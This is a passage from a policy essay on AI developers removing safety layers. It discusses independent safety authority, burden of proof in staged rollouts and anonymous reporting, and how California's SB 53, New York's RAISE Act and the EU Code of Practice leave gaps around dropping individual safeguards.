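Deciding whether a layer can go is in some respects easier for AI than for nuclear reactors. An AI developer can attack its own safeguards whenever it wants, while a reactor operator cannot cause a meltdown to test the plant's defenses. The developer can also restore many layers quickly. These advantages are greatest for ordinary misuse of a model running on the developer's own servers. They help much less with rare catastrophes or with models whose weights are already public.

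### Who should have the power to refuse

Barkett and colleagues doubt that new rules alone will help, because organizations can normalize deviance while following every rule. That objection applies to the removal procedure too. A company could complete all seven steps with easy tests and a lenient limit, then raise the limit when it became inconvenient.

A company's safety staff should report to someone outside the chain of managers responsible for shipping products, and those managers should not be able to overrule a decision to delay or halt a release. The company should document each safety objection, answer it in writing and send it to someone who is not under pressure to ship. Before a release, staff should hold a pre-mortem, in which they imagine that the release has failed and work out which decisions could have led to the failure.

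Barkett and colleagues also want to reverse the burden of proof in staged rollouts, where the next stage often goes ahead unless somebody finds a problem. They would require positive evidence of safety at each stage and enforceable criteria for a rollback. Each more capable model would need its own evidence, with earlier successes serving as "precedent rather than proof." The same standard would suit removals. A team that wants to drop a layer would have to show that the remaining layers are adequate, and a year without incidents would not be enough.

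An independent safety team may know less about the product and may keep safeguards that do more harm than good. But Srinivasan and colleagues got better results from AI teams with a safety lead, which gives some support, though only by analogy, for giving one party real authority.

An approval process can't catch a layer that lapses in practice, because nobody proposes the change. A reviewer who has started approving cases without reading them is unlikely to say so if they could lose their job for it. Barkett and colleagues recommend an anonymous, no-fault reporting system like the one American aviation uses. Marais and Leveson describe how reports of near-collisions tripled when the US aviation regulator promised not to punish pilots who made them, then fell to about a sixth after it withdrew the promise.

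Barkett and colleagues also call for outside evaluators with independent funding and access that doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation. These evaluators could test the whole stack before and after removing a layer. This would largely answer the objection that a company can satisfy its own procedure, but the evaluators would still need a limit to test against.

### Legal duties when a framework changes

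California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it every year. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

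The law does not list the safeguards a developer must use. A developer that commits to a particular classifier in its framework breaks its own rules if it drops the classifier without revising the framework and explaining why. If it commits only to "appropriate safeguards," it may be able to drop the classifier without notice. The law therefore gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, although it also prohibits materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, but turning off a classifier that runs alongside an unchanged model may not count as modifying the model.

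New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, including the requirement to publish and justify material changes to a framework. It has the same gap because it regulates the published framework more directly than it regulates the safeguards.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to covering individual safeguards. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must record how and why they change their frameworks and send updates to the EU's AI Office within five business days. For each model that poses a systemic risk, they must also submit a report that describes its safeguards, explains why the remaining risk is acceptable and identifies what would undermine that explanation. If a company has reason to believe that the explanation no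 longer holds, it must update the report. Removing an important classifier could therefore require an update even if the framework stayed the same.

The company is still the first to judge whether a removal undermines its case. If it tests each removal separately against the original stack, it could honestly conclude that none of them does. The state laws and the EU code don't limit the total risk that a series of removals may add, and they generally don't require a developer to get outside approval before removing a safeguard.
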